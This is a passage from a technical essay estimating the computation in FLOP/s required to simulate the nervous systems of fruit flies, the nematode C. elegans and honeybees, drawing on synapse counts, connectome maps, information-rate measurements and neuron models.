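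Six photoreceptors that receive light from the same direction connect to each monopolar cell, each through about 220 release sites, for a total of about 1,320. Anatomists made these counts in the housefly, which is smaller. The experimenters could not record from a photoreceptor and its monopolar cell at the same time, so they estimated the noise added by the synapses from separate recordings of each cell type.

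In bright light, the monopolar cell was most reliable at around 50 Hz, where its signal was as precise as a count of about a million random events per second. Dividing the synapses' share of the noise among all the release sites gives at most 540 events per second per site. The release rate changes by about twice the percentage that the light does, so 135 randomly timed vesicles per second at each site would be enough to explain the result. An earlier study estimated 240, while measurements of a graded synapse in the goldfish retina gave only 23. One possible explanation for the lower figure in goldfish is that the fly's synapses release vesicles more regularly than they would at random, and so need fewer than these estimates suggest.

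A photoreceptor's 220 release sites all receive the same voltage, so a computer can treat them as one connection. Having many sites averages out the randomness of vesicle release, but a computer can leave that randomness out or add the right amount of noise to the total. If the signal extends to 100 Hz, updating all 1,320 sites separately takes 528,000 FLOP/s, while updating six connections takes 2,400. An estimate based on the number of release sites would therefore be 220 times too high in this part of the fly's brain.

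A single fixed weight would not capture how each connection behaves, though. When the light suddenly dimmed, transmission seemed to stop for about 15 milliseconds. The synapse also amplified small signals by a factor of about 2.5 during the bright part of the cycle and about 7 during the dim part. Even if modeling these effects takes 10 FLOP per sample instead of 2, the six connections together need only 12,000 FLOP/s.

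### Why bits do not convert into FLOP

Experimenters often report the performance of graded cells in bits per second, which offers another starting point for an estimate. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, measured photoreceptors in four species of fly, using repeated flicker much as in the blowfly experiments. They separated signal from noise at each frequency and applied Shannon's formula:

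information rate = the sum over all frequencies of log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

If the signal has three times the power of the noise, for example, each hertz of bandwidth contributes log₂(1 + 3) = 2 bits per second. In the brightest light, each photoreceptor carried about 200 bits per second in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, 510 in its larger relative *D. virilis*, 955 in the blowfly and 1,130 in the flesh fly.

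Graded synapses between neurons can carry information at similar rates. In *Reliability of signal transfer at a tonically transmitting, graded potential synapse*, Simmons and De Ruyter Van Steveninck (2005) studied the locust's ocellar neurons again, controlling the voltage of the sending cell and recording the response of the receiving one. The synapse carried up to 450 bits per second when the input varied randomly. When the voltage rose or fell slowly, the synapse could convey about 20 distinct levels, which is 4.3 bits per reading. At that resolution, 450 bits per second is equivalent to about 105 readings per second. One multiply-add (2 FLOP) per reading gives 210 FLOP/s, almost the same as the sampling estimate for a 50 Hz signal.

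The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both this calculation and the sampling method assume one multiply-add per reading. Measurements of information don't support that assumption. An information rate describes how well someone could infer the input from the output, regardless of what happens in between. A copper wire can carry billions of bits per second without computing anything. A program that tests whether a large number is prime can run for a week and produce a single bit.

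Spider touch receptors provide another example, this time in a neuron. *The efficiency of sensory information coding by mechanoreceptor neurons* (1997) reports how much information the cell could carry at successive stages of its response. The current that flowed when the experimenters held the voltage fixed could carry about 1,400 bits per second, and the graded voltage could carry more than 2,000. Once the cell turned this voltage into spikes, the capacity dropped to about 200. A model that produces the spikes still needs more computation than a model of the graded voltage, because it has to do everything the graded model does and then apply a threshold. Measuring computation in bits would instead suggest that the cell does about a tenth as much after firing spikes as before.

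The number of bits also depends on the stimulus. In the fly experiments, information rates rose with the brightness of the light. More recently, *Microsaccadic sampling of moving image information provides Drosophila hyperacute vision* recorded the responses of fruit fly photoreceptors to fast, high-contrast bursts of light and found two to four times as much information as earlier studies had estimated. A computer would not need four times as many operations to simulate the same cells responding to a different stimulus.

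Allowing one FLOP per bit gives figures close to those from sampling only because fly photoreceptors are noisy. The fruit fly's photoreceptors carry very little information above 100 Hz, while the flesh fly's carry almost half of theirs between 100 and 300 Hz. Sampling therefore gives 400 FLOP/s for the fruit fly and 1,200 for the flesh fly, compared with 200 and 1,130 at one FLOP per bit. The figures are close because each sample carries between one and two bits on average, and a multiply-add is two operations. Less noise would increase the number of bits without changing the number of operations.

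Carlsmith briefly discusses a "communication method" that uses the brain's internal bandwidth as evidence of its computational capacity, but has not checked the resulting estimates. For small animals, information rates are most useful for choosing B, because they show the frequencies at which a cell's signal disappears into the noise.

### Slow signals and fast ones

The number of operations per second in a graded synapse depends mainly on how fast its signals change. Vesicle counts in the worm are one reason to think that many of these signals change more slowly than 50 Hz. If a muscle cell receives 25 vesicles per second in total, it receives one every 40 milliseconds on average. The muscle could not follow a 50 Hz signal with so few vesicles, because the signal completes two full cycles in that time. Sampling the synapse 100 times a second would then mostly record the random timing of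 single vesicles. This applies to weak activity, however, because a strong stimulus releases about 120 vesicles onto the muscle at once, enough to mark a sudden change clearly.

Natural selection also tends to favour slow signals. In *Principles of Neural Design*, Sterling and Laughlin (2015) argue that sending more information takes disproportionately more resources, so brains should send only what they need, as slowly as they can. A worm that gained nothing from 50 Hz signals would probably not have evolved them. But we can't use this argument to calculate how fast any particular synapse signals, and we should still expect fast signals wherever an animal benefits from speed.

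Noise also limits precision. In his earlier experiment on the locust, Simmons found that the synapse could distinguish two signals only if they differed by about 2 millivolts. The straight part of the curve covered about 10 millivolts, so the synapse could convey only about five levels. In the later experiment, with better control of the sending cell, he found 20. Even 20 levels fit in a five-bit number, while a standard floating-point number has 32 bits. Lower precision makes each operation simpler but does not reduce the number of operations, and a FLOP count does not depend on how precise each one is.

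Having few levels reduces the count for a cell whose voltage is steady most of the time. The computer can store the current from each synapse and update it only when the signal moves to a new level. If that happens ten times a second, ten multiply-adds are enough, or 20 FLOP/s instead of 200. This is similar to the event-based count, with level changes in place of spikes. The method takes more operations than regular sampling when the voltage keeps moving quickly through its whole range. For example, a 50 Hz signal that sweeps through 20 levels and back crosses 1,900 boundaries per second.

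The best evidence for higher operation counts comes from vision. The flesh fly's photoreceptors carry signals up to 300 Hz, so they need six times as many samples as a 50 Hz cell. Insects that fly more slowly seem to need fewer samples. *Visual Coding in Locust Photoreceptors* found that all the information lay below 100 Hz. The photoreceptors of one species are therefore a poor guide to those of another, and an estimate for a whole insect should not apply the flesh fly's figure to every graded cell.

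In the vertebrate retina, photoreceptors and most of the bipolar cells they signal to use graded potentials. Spikes mostly begin with the ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain. Odermatt, Nikolaev and Lagnado (2012), in *Encoding of Luminance and Contrast by Linear and Nonlinear Synapses in the Retina*, used fluorescent proteins to watch bipolar cells release transmitter in live zebrafish. The most efficient synapses used one vesicle per second for each distinguishable level of brightness, so a synapse can signal steady brightness with very little activity.

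In about half of the synapses, an increase in brightness raised the release rate at some light levels and lowered it at others. A single weight cannot reproduce this, so a model of such a synapse needs a curve with a peak and a trough. If the curve takes 10 FLOP and the multiply-add takes 2, a 50 Hz synapse needs 1,200 FLOP/s. Different synapses respond to different ranges of brightness, so a model may not be able to share one curve among all of a cell's synapses.

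### Gap junctions

Gap junctions also act continuously. At four operations per update, simulating one takes 4,000 FLOP/s with updates every millisecond. If neither cell's voltage contains frequencies above 50 Hz, 100 updates a second may be enough, which would reduce the computation to 400 FLOP/s, twice that for a graded chemical synapse.

This saving depends on how tightly the junction couples the cells. Current flows from the cell with the higher voltage to the other until the two are equal, and a strong junction does this quickly. Suppose the voltage difference has a time constant of 2 milliseconds, so that it falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in that time. The simplest simulation method calculates the current at the start of each time step and holds it constant until the next. With steps of 10 milliseconds, this moves five times the charge needed to equalize the voltages.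 A difference of 1 millivolt becomes 4 millivolts in the opposite direction, then 16 in the original direction, and the simulation soon fails.

The modeller can avoid this by taking steps of a millisecond or less, which brings the computation back to at least 4,000 FLOP/s. A better method uses the exact formula for how the difference shrinks, and can keep the longer steps. If the junction is strong enough to hold two cells at almost the same voltage, a model can treat them as one cell and drop the junction. Simulating a strong gap junction can therefore take a lot of computation or almost none, depending on the method.

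Leaving gap junctions out is riskier. Zanichelli and colleagues include them among the features whose importance for brain emulation is still poorly understood, but at least one of the worm's behaviours depends on them. In *Regulation of Synaptic Transmission at the Caenorhabditis elegans M4 Neuromuscular Junction*, Steciuk, Cheong and colleagues (2014) studied the muscles at the back of the pharynx, the pump the worm uses to eat. The motor neuron M4 has a chemical synapse onto these muscles, but the synapse is silent in normal worms. The muscles contract because gap junctions carry the signal from neighbouring muscles. Mutants without this electrical connection have few contractions there and grow poorly on some foods, although activating the silent synapse can compensate.

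These gap junctions connect muscle cells, so a count limited to neurons would omit them. The same count would include M4's chemical synapse, which contributes nothing to the contractions in a normal worm.

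## A worked estimate for the nematode C. elegans

An adult hermaphrodite of *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, 279 of them belong to the main (somatic) nervous system, 20 control the pharynx, and 3 have no synapses with other neurons. The number of chemical synapses is less certain, with published totals ranging from about 5,000 to more than 20,000.

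### Why the synapse counts disagree

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the 1986 wiring diagram by White and colleagues was a composite of five worms, including a larva and a male. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, revised it with new electron micrographs and filled a large gap in its coverage of the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Cook and colleagues re-mapped both sexes in 2019, and the WormWiring website distributes their data. *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* uses 20,589 chemical synapses from that site. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, reconstructed the brains of eight worms of different ages, from hatching to adulthood.

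| Map | Coverage | Chemical synapses | Gap junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, 1986 | Whole animal | about 5,000, plus 2,000 onto muscle | about 600 |
| Varshney and colleagues | 279 somatic neurons | 6,393 | 890 |
| WormWiring data | 300 neurons | 20,589 | 2,167 |
| Witvliet and colleagues, adults | Brain only, including synapses onto muscle | about 8,000 | left out |

Much of the gap between 6,393 and 20,589 probably arises because the two counts use different units. Cook and colleagues weighted each synapse by the number of consecutive tissue slices it spans, so larger synapses add more to the summed weights. The WormWiring data have 5.7 "synapses" for each connection from one neuron to another, while the 2011 map has 2.9. An estimate in FLOP should not count slices, because a synapse that spans four slices still needs only one multiply-add per sample, with a larger weight.

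The newer map also has more connections. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* reports 6,334 in the 2019 map, chemical and electrical together, and 2,990 in an older one. Some of the additions are synapses that earlier maps missed. Varshney and colleagues had only sparse images of several nerve cords, and antibody staining showed that their map lacked some of the chemical synapses there. Gap junctions are hard to see in tissue prepared in the usual ways. Annotators also make mistakes. Witvliet and colleagues checked a later annotation of one of the original worms and found that it included only one of more than 50 synapses onto a particular head muscle.

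The counts also differ in how they treat a release site that faces several cells. Varshney and colleagues could not tell from the images which of the cells receives the signal, so they counted them all. Witvliet and colleagues treated every cell within 100 nanometres of a release site as a possible receiver, and their total seems to count each receiver separately, as a FLOP estimate requires. They report about 800 connections at hatching, with an average of 1.7 synapses each, which comes to 1,360, close to their total of 1,300.

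Some of the disagreement is real variation between worms. The brain has about 1,300 synapses at hatching and 8,000 in adulthood, and even genetically identical worms differ. About 43 per cent of the connections that Witvliet and colleagues found were not present in every animal, but these were mostly weak and contained only 16 per cent of the synapses.

The estimate below uses 7,500 chemical synapses, including those onto muscle. If the true number were 20,000, the synapse term would rise less than threefold. Counting all the contacts between the same two neurons as one connection would give the 2,194 connections of the 2011 map and reduce the term by about 70 per cent.

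### Which neurons spike, and how fast the others signal

For decades biologists thought that *C. elegans* had no spiking neurons. In 2018 Qiang Liu, Cori Bargmann and two colleagues reported that AWA, a neuron that detects smells, fires action potentials (Rockefeller University, *In tiny worms, researchers find spiking neurons*). Jiang, Su and colleagues later found action potentials in two motor neurons, AVL and DVB, which make the worm defecate about every 45 seconds (*C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials*, 2022). They injected current into the cells through an electrode and recorded all-or-nothing pulses once the voltage passed a threshold. When they removed calcium from the surrounding fluid, AVL's pulses disappeared. Imaging in freely moving worms suggests that AVL's spike travels from the head to the tail and sets off DVB through a gap junction.

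Most of the other recorded cells do not spike. Jiang and colleagues list six non-spiking types. The newest recordings are in *Generation of biophysical neuron model parameters from recorded electrophysiological responses* (Kim, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which models nine non-spiking types, six of them from new data. Two types appear in both papers, so together they cover 13 non-spiking types, compared with three that spike. These cells are not a random sample, so the ratio can't be extended to all 302 neurons, but it agrees with the general view that most of the neurons are non-spiking.

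The spikes of AVL and DVB are also very slow. They last nearly 400 milliseconds at half their height, compared with about one millisecond for a typical mammalian spike. Sampling the voltage 100 times a second would give nearly 40 readings per spike, which is ample. Sampling it once a second, roughly the rate that Cotra's figure implies, would miss most spikes.

It is less clear that the other neurons need 100 samples a second. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings by Atanas and colleagues that cover about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 moving worms. These recordings measure calcium 1.7 times a second, so they cannot show signals faster than about 0.85 Hz. Newer voltage indicators allow 20 to 250 readings a second, but only in individual neurons and for a minute or less. Nobody has therefore measured the highest frequency that matters across the whole nervous system. Assuming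 50 Hz, which gives 100 samples a second, is cautious, and many cells may need only a tenth of that rate.

The estimate leaves out the worm's 95 body-wall muscle cells, because a simulation would normally treat muscles as part of the body. *Biophysical modeling and experimental analysis of the dynamics of C. elegans* reports, from recordings published in 2025, that these cells fire action potentials. Including them would add 475,000 FLOP/s at 5,000 FLOP/s per cell, or 1.1e8 FLOP/s if they were modeled as Hodgkin-Huxley cells.

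### Signals outside the wiring

The worm's defecation spikes start when its intestine releases a peptide called NLP-40, which binds to receptors on AVL and DVB. Both neurons respond within seconds. No wiring diagram includes this signal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors, and that researchers have matched 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor it activates. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues mapped the resulting network in 2023 and found hub neurons rich in dense-core vesicles, the packets that hold peptides. Light-activation experiments by Randi and colleagues that year indicated that many fast effects of one neuron on another also depend on these vesicles.

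A model could handle all of this in two steps:

1. For each of 300 peptides, add up the release from 302 neurons, at 2 FLOP per neuron. This takes about 181,000 FLOP.
2. For each of 461 peptide-receptor pairs, calculate the effect on 302 neurons, again at 2 FLOP each. This takes about 278,000 FLOP.

One update of the whole system therefore takes about 460,000 FLOP, which gives 4.6e5 FLOP/s at one update a second and 4.6e6 FLOP/s at ten. These figures are generous in assuming that every neuron releases every peptide and has every receptor. However, they also treat each peptide as evenly mixed through the body, which makes them too low, because a peptide that acts mainly on nearby cells would need some extra arithmetic for distance. At ten updates a second, the peptides could roughly double the estimate for the whole worm.

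We can also set an upper bound on the computation needed for all the worm's connections without a synapse count. Suppose every neuron can affect every other one, by any route, and a single weight describes each effect. There are 302 × 301 = 90,902 such effects. At 100 samples a second and 2 FLOP per sample, they require 1.8e7 FLOP/s. New synapses between the same neurons cannot raise this bound, because a model can add them to the existing weight. It would rise only if some effects needed more than a single weight, for example if both a fast and a slow signal ran between the same two cells, or if the synapses changed with use.

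### The estimate at each level of detail

The table gives the cost of the worm's synapses and neurons at increasing levels of detail, using the prices from the earlier sections.

| Level of detail | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per synapse per second | 7,500 × 1 | 7.5e3 |
| Graded synapses | 7,500 × 100 samples × 2 FLOP | 1.5e6 |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons | 302 × 5,000 to 13,000 | 1.5e6 to 3.9e6 |
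| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 302 × 1,200,000 | 3.6e8 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with many compartments | 3.6e8 × 1,000 to 5,000 | 3.6e11 to 1.8e12 |

A model that combines graded synapses with integrate-and-fire neurons requires 3.0e6 to 5.4e6 FLOP/s. For a cell that doesn't spike, the model can keep the leak and the sum of inputs and use the threshold operation for something else.

The multiplier for many compartments is only illustrative. Splitting each neuron into 100 compartments multiplies the computation by 100. Kim and colleagues use the most detailed model of worm neurons, which has 16 ion currents compared with three in the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, so each update takes perhaps five times as much computation. Current flows quickly between short neighbouring compartments, so simple numerical methods need shorter time steps, which could multiply the computation by another 2 to 10.

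### Which level the biology supports

The worm's anatomy gives little reason to use 100 compartments. Varshney and colleagues describe most of its neurons as having one or two unbranched fibres, with synapses spread along them. Five compartments per neuron would allow for inputs and outputs that share a fibre, and would require 302 × 5 × 5,000 = 7.6e6 FLOP/s.

The case for ion channels is better, because some worm neurons do more than add up their inputs. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* found that AIA, an interneuron in the smell pathway, responds reliably only when several sensory neurons signal together, much like an AND gate. AIA is bistable, meaning its voltage tends to settle at one of two levels, whereas a plain leaky integrator has only one. Kim and colleagues also class three of their nine neurons as bistable.

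A cubic equation can reproduce this behaviour without a full Hodgkin-Huxley model, because it can have two stable levels with an unstable one between them. Adding a cubic term to a leaky integrator takes three or four more operations per update, bringing the total to about 9 FLOP per millisecond, compared with 13 for Izhikevich's model.

Kim and colleagues' 16-current model has 203 parameters. They fixed most of these and used a trained neural network to set the other 47. The resulting models reproduced the recorded voltages of the nine neurons with a median error of 2.5 millivolts, compared with an average difference of 4.8 millivolts between repeated recordings from real neurons. But earlier Hodgkin-Huxley models with 22 parameters also fitted three of these neurons well, and quite different parameter values can produce nearly the same voltage. The fits therefore show that the detailed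 model is sufficient for single cells, but not that all 16 currents are necessary.

The figure of 3.6e8 also assumes ten updates per millisecond, the rate used to trace fast spikes. If one update per millisecond is enough for the worm's slow voltages, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons require 302 × 120 × 1,000 = 3.6e7 FLOP/s. Whether that is enough depends on the cell's fastest channels, which may need shorter steps even when the voltage changes slowly.

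A direct test would be to simulate the same worm at several levels of detail and see which versions behave correctly. Boyden and Körding (2025) argue in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that there are too few data to build a whole-worm model from measured interactions between neurons. The measurements of molecules, wiring and activity also come from different worms, which makes them hard to combine. Until better data exist, the choice of level of detail has to rest on single-cell recordings like those above. These recordings support a model with graded synapses and simple, mostly non-spiking neurons, and the next table adds up its parts.

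| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2,194 × 200 = 4.4e5 | 7,500 × 200 = 1.5e6 | 7,500 × 600 = 4.5e6 |
| Gap junctions | 514 × 400 = 2.1e5 | 890 × 400 = 3.6e5 | 890 × 4,000 = 3.6e6 |
| Neurons | 302 × 500 = 1.5e5 | 302 × 5,000 = 1.5e6 | 302 × 13,000 = 3.9e6 |
| Neuropeptides | 4.6e5 × 0.1 = 4.6e4 | 4.6e5 × 1 = 4.6e5 | 4.6e5 × 10 = 4.6e6 |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | **8.4e5** | **3.8e6** | **1.7e7** |

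The low column merges all contacts between the same two neurons into one, updates each neuron 100 times a second instead of 1,000, and updates the peptides every ten seconds. The high column includes synapses that change with use, strong gap junctions that need an update every millisecond, and enough arithmetic to model bistable neurons.

A reasonable central range for an active adult is therefore 1e6 to 2e7 FLOP/s, with a middle value of about 4e6. This middle value is 400 times Cotra's figure of 1e4. Chemical synapses and neurons each contribute about 1.5e6, so no single part accounts for the difference.

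The true requirement could lie outside this range. If 5 Hz is fast enough for every electrical signal in the worm, the low total falls to about 1.3e5 FLOP/s, which is still 13 times Cotra's figure. If simulating the worm's neurons requires Hodgkin-Huxley models with short time steps, the total is close to 4e8 FLOP/s.

### How typical is C. elegans?

The evolution calculation needs a figure for an average nematode, and *C. elegans* is one species among tens of thousands. Its neuron count may be fairly typical. *Ascaris suum*, a parasite of pigs, grows to 30 centimetres or more, hundreds of times the length of *C. elegans*, but it also has about 300 neurons, and its motor neurons use graded signals too. However, anatomists have counted all the neurons in very few species, and there has been little study of the most common species in soil and seabed mud, where most nematodes live.

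Sex makes a small difference to the neuron count. A male *C. elegans* has about 80 more neurons than a hermaphrodite, mostly for mating. In a species where half the adults are male, a similar surplus would raise the average neuron count by about 13 per cent.

Age matters more, because many living nematodes are juveniles. *C. elegans* hatches with 222 of its 302 adult neurons but, judging by synapse counts in the brain, only about a sixth of its adult synapses. If a newly hatched worm's gap junctions require as much computation as an adult's, the middle estimate for it is about 2e6 FLOP/s, roughly half the adult figure.

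Temperature probably lowers the average further. Witvliet and colleagues raised their worms at 22.5 °C, while much of the world's soil and nearly all of the deep seabed is far colder. Many biological processes slow by a factor of two or three for every 10 degrees of cooling. At 2.5 °C, a worm's signals might therefore change four to nine times more slowly and need proportionally fewer samples. Species that live in the cold have partly adapted to it, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

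Some nematodes are also dormant at any given time. When food runs out, young *C. elegans* can enter a long-lived stage called the dauer. Dauers move little but still respond to touch and smell, so their nervous systems continue to work. Many soil species can survive drying out by suspending almost all activity, and a dried worm performs no neural computation. If a third of all nematodes were dried out, the average computation per nematode would fall by a third.

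Together, youth, cold and dormancy could plausibly reduce the average to about 1e6 FLOP/s, roughly a quarter of the figure for an active adult in a warm laboratory. These corrections are rough guesses, so the range for an average living nematode should be about 1e5 to 1e7 FLOP/s, wider than the one for *C. elegans*.

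## Worked estimates for the fruit fly and the honeybee

Researchers have mapped the whole central nervous system of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, so an estimate for the fly can start from counted neurons and synapses, as it did for the worm. The honeybee has several times as many neurons and no such map, so its synapse count has to be estimated from its brain volume and small tissue samples.

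### The fly's neurons and synapses

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the brain of one female fly, reconstructed from electron micrographs. The brain has 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million chemical synapses between them. This total counts each pairing of a sending site with a receiving site as one synapse, as a FLOP estimate requires.

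The 54.5 million are fewer than half of the synapses in the brain. Software detected about 130 million, but a synapse enters the wiring diagram only if the neurons on both sides are known. Most receiving sites are on thin twigs, and proofreaders traced only 44.7 per cent of all receiving sites back to a neuron. Two later maps add the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male, and *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps another female.

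| Map | Coverage | Neurons | Synapses detected | Synapses between identified neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorkenwald and colleagues | Female brain | 139,255 | 130 million | 54.5 million |
| Berg and colleagues | Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 312 million | 125 million |
| Bates and colleagues | Female brain and nerve cord, without the first visual layer | 155,916 | not used here | 18% of those detected |

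The male map appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The software used to make it found 81 per cent of the real synapses, and 82 per cent of its detections were correct. The numbers of missed and false synapses are nearly equal, so the true total for this fly is also about 3e8. Some of the increase over 130 million comes from the nerve cord. Better detection probably explains much of the rest, since missed synapses are the most common error in the 2024 map. A fly therefore has between 5e7 and 3e8 synapses, depending on what one counts.

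A brain-only count omits about 20,000 neurons in the nerve cord, which handle much of the control of the legs and wings. Bates and colleagues found that the strongest influences on motor neurons mostly come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, through local loops. Signals from the brain coordinate these loops. A model of the brain alone could compute a walking direction, but it would need something else to move the legs.

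The neuron count looks secure, although another method gave a much higher one. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, broke up fly brains, stained the nuclei, counted a sample under a microscope and estimated 199,380 neurons per brain. Berg and colleagues found only 141,780 neuronal nuclei in their images of the brain and nerve cord together. Most of the difference is in the central brain, where Raji and Potter report 101,140 neurons and Dorkenwald and colleagues found 32,388 that lie entirely within it. The images are the better evidence because they show each cell in place. The newest honeybee count also relies on nuclei from broken-up brains, so it may have a similar error.

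### How often insect neurons fire

No experiment has recorded every spike in an insect brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. An estimate of the average firing rate must therefore combine recordings from a few cell types, whose rates differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

Kenyon cells, the small neurons of the mushroom bodies, are among the least active neurons in the insect brain. The mushroom bodies are a pair of brain centres that insects use for smell and learning. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, describes Kenyon cells' responses to odours in bees as sparse and brief. In flies and locusts, a Kenyon cell at rest typically fires about once every ten seconds or less. By contrast, smell receptor neurons in the fly's antennae often fire around ten times a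 second with no odour present. H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, can exceed 100 spikes per second when the scene moves in its preferred direction.

The average should give more weight to neurons with more outgoing synapses, because each of their spikes requires more additions. Suppose that, among spiking neurons, Kenyon cells make 5 per cent of the synapses and fire 0.1 times a second, fast sensory and motion cells make 10 per cent and fire 50 times, and all the others fire 5 times:

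0.05 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.85 × 5 = 9.3 spikes per second

The shares are guesses and the rates are round numbers. If the fast cells average 20 spikes per second and the others 1, the overall average is about 3. If the rates are 100 and 10, it is about 18. The few fast cells account for more than half of the average, and the Kenyon cells hardly affect it, however sparsely they fire.

An insect synapse may therefore receive about ten spikes per second, compared with the one or fewer that Carlsmith assumes for the human brain, so synapses make up a larger share of the estimate. At 5,000 FLOP/s per neuron and 1 FLOP per spike at each synapse, the fly's 54.5 million identified synapses need as much computation as its neurons when each synapse receives 13 spikes per second. For all 130 million synapses, that rate falls to about 5 spikes per second.

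### The share of graded neurons

Many of the fly's neurons do not fire spikes. Most of these are probably in the optic lobes, the parts of the brain behind the eyes. A wiring diagram does not show which cells spike, but the cell counts set rough limits on how many do.

The lower limit includes only the photoreceptors and the large monopolar cells that receive their signals. Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 11,118 photoreceptors from the compound eyes. At eight per facet, that makes about 1,390 facets, each with five monopolar cells. The photoreceptors and monopolar cells together number about 18,000, or 13 per cent of the total. The upper limit treats every photoreceptor and every neuron confined to the optic lobes as graded, which gives 88,654 neurons, or 64 per cent. The real share is in between, because recordings have found graded signals in many cells deeper in the optic lobes and spikes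 in others.

Optic-lobe neurons are small, so their share of the synapses is lower than their share of the neurons. The optic lobes contain 0.0072 of the brain's 0.0175 cubic millimetres of neuropil, the tissue where neurons make their synapses. Synapses are divided in roughly the same proportions, so at most about 41 per cent of the fly's synapses are graded. If only photoreceptors and monopolar cells are graded, and they have a proportional share of the optic lobes' synapses, the figure is about 8 per cent. A middle assumption is 20 per cent.

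Even a modest share of graded synapses greatly affects the estimate, because a graded synapse that carries signals up to 50 Hz needs 200 FLOP/s, twenty times as much as one that receives ten spikes a second.

### The estimate for the fly

With the same levels of detail as for the worm, the calculation for the fly's brain is:

5.45e7 synapses × 1 operation per second = about 5e7 FLOP/s

139,255 integrate-and-fire neurons × 5,000 to 13,000 = 7e8 to 1.8e9 FLOP/s

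139,255 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons × 1,200,000 = 1.7e11 FLOP/s

The lowest figure depends entirely on the synapse count, and would be 3e8 with the male's 312 million synapses. The neuron counts are accurate enough that the other two figures depend almost entirely on the choice of neuron model. Neither of those two includes synapses. The next table adds them, and estimates graded and spiking synapses separately.

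| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded synapses | 8.9e5 × 200 = 1.8e8 | 1.1e7 × 200 = 2.2e9 | 5.3e7 × 600 = 3.2e10 |
| Spiking synapses | 1.0e7 × 3 = 3.1e7 | 4.4e7 × 10 = 4.4e8 | 7.7e7 × 20 × 5 = 7.7e9 |
| Neurons | 139,255 × 5,000 = 7.0e8 | 139,255 × 5,000 = 7.0e8 | 139,255 × 13,000 = 1.8e9 |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | **9.1e8** | **3.3e9** | **4.1e10** |

The low column counts all the synapses between the same two neurons as one connection. In the male map, 125 million synapses form 25.6 million connections, so merging divides the count by about five. The high column uses all 130 million detected synapses, treats every synapse in the optic lobes as graded, and adds four operations per sample or spike for synapses that change with use. The middle column uses the 54.5 million identified synapses without merging any. This omits many real synapses but also counts synapses separately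 when a model could combine them, so the two errors partly offset each other.

A reasonable range for the fly's brain is therefore 1e9 to 4e10 FLOP/s, with a middle value of about 3e9. The male's brain and nerve cord together have 20 per cent more neurons, which suggests about 4e9 FLOP/s for a whole fly, a thousand times the middle value for the worm. Neurons account for most of the low estimate, and graded synapses for most of the middle and high estimates. The main uncertainty is how many synapses are graded and how many of them a model can merge, since firing rates affect a much smaller part of the total.

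Gap junctions are missing from the table because the 2024 images were not sharp enough to identify them. The worm has about one for every seven chemical synapses. At that ratio the fly would have 7.6 million, and at 400 FLOP/s each they would add 3e9 FLOP/s, nearly doubling the middle estimate. Nobody knows whether the ratio applies to flies. Neuropeptides would add less, about 2e8 FLOP/s at one update a second, based on the two-step calculation used for the worm and the worm's numbers of peptides and receptors.

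Some large fly neurons also have branches that work partly independently. An extreme example is CT1, a visual neuron that sends signals to 6,399 others. Replacing the CT1 cell in each optic lobe with one small unit per facet of the eye would add about 1,400 units and 7e6 FLOP/s, or 1 per cent of the neuron term. Splitting every neuron in the brain into five units would raise the neuron term to 3.5e9 FLOP/s and roughly double the middle total.

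### Honeybee neurons

The highest published neuron count for a worker honeybee is more than 50% above the lowest. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* lists about 960,000 neurons, from a 2001 review, while *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000. In a 2021 comparison of bees, wasps and ants, Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg blended each brain and counted nuclei in the resulting liquid, a method described by Stolte (2021) in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*. They found 613,000 cells in the honeybee brain, with a standard deviation of 128,000, as quoted in albertcardona's post *The honeybee brain hosts over 600,000 neurons*. An earlier estimate from brain sections was 850,000.

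The 613,000 includes cells that are not neurons. In the flies and mosquitoes that Raji and Potter examined, about 89 per cent of brain cells were neurons. The same share would give the bee about 550,000 neurons. Blended brains do not always produce low counts, as the fly shows, so the newest figure does not settle how many neurons the bee has. The estimate below uses 550,000 to 960,000 neurons, with a middle value of 750,000. This range spans less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of synapses.

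### Inferring the bee's synapses

One way to estimate the synapse count is to give each bee neuron as many synapses as a fly neuron has. With 391 identified synapses per neuron, 613,000 cells would have 2.4e8. But bee neurons are larger, and in the fly, neurons with longer branches have more synapses. Brain volume is therefore probably a better guide:

synapses = brain volume × share of neuropil × synapses per cubic micrometre

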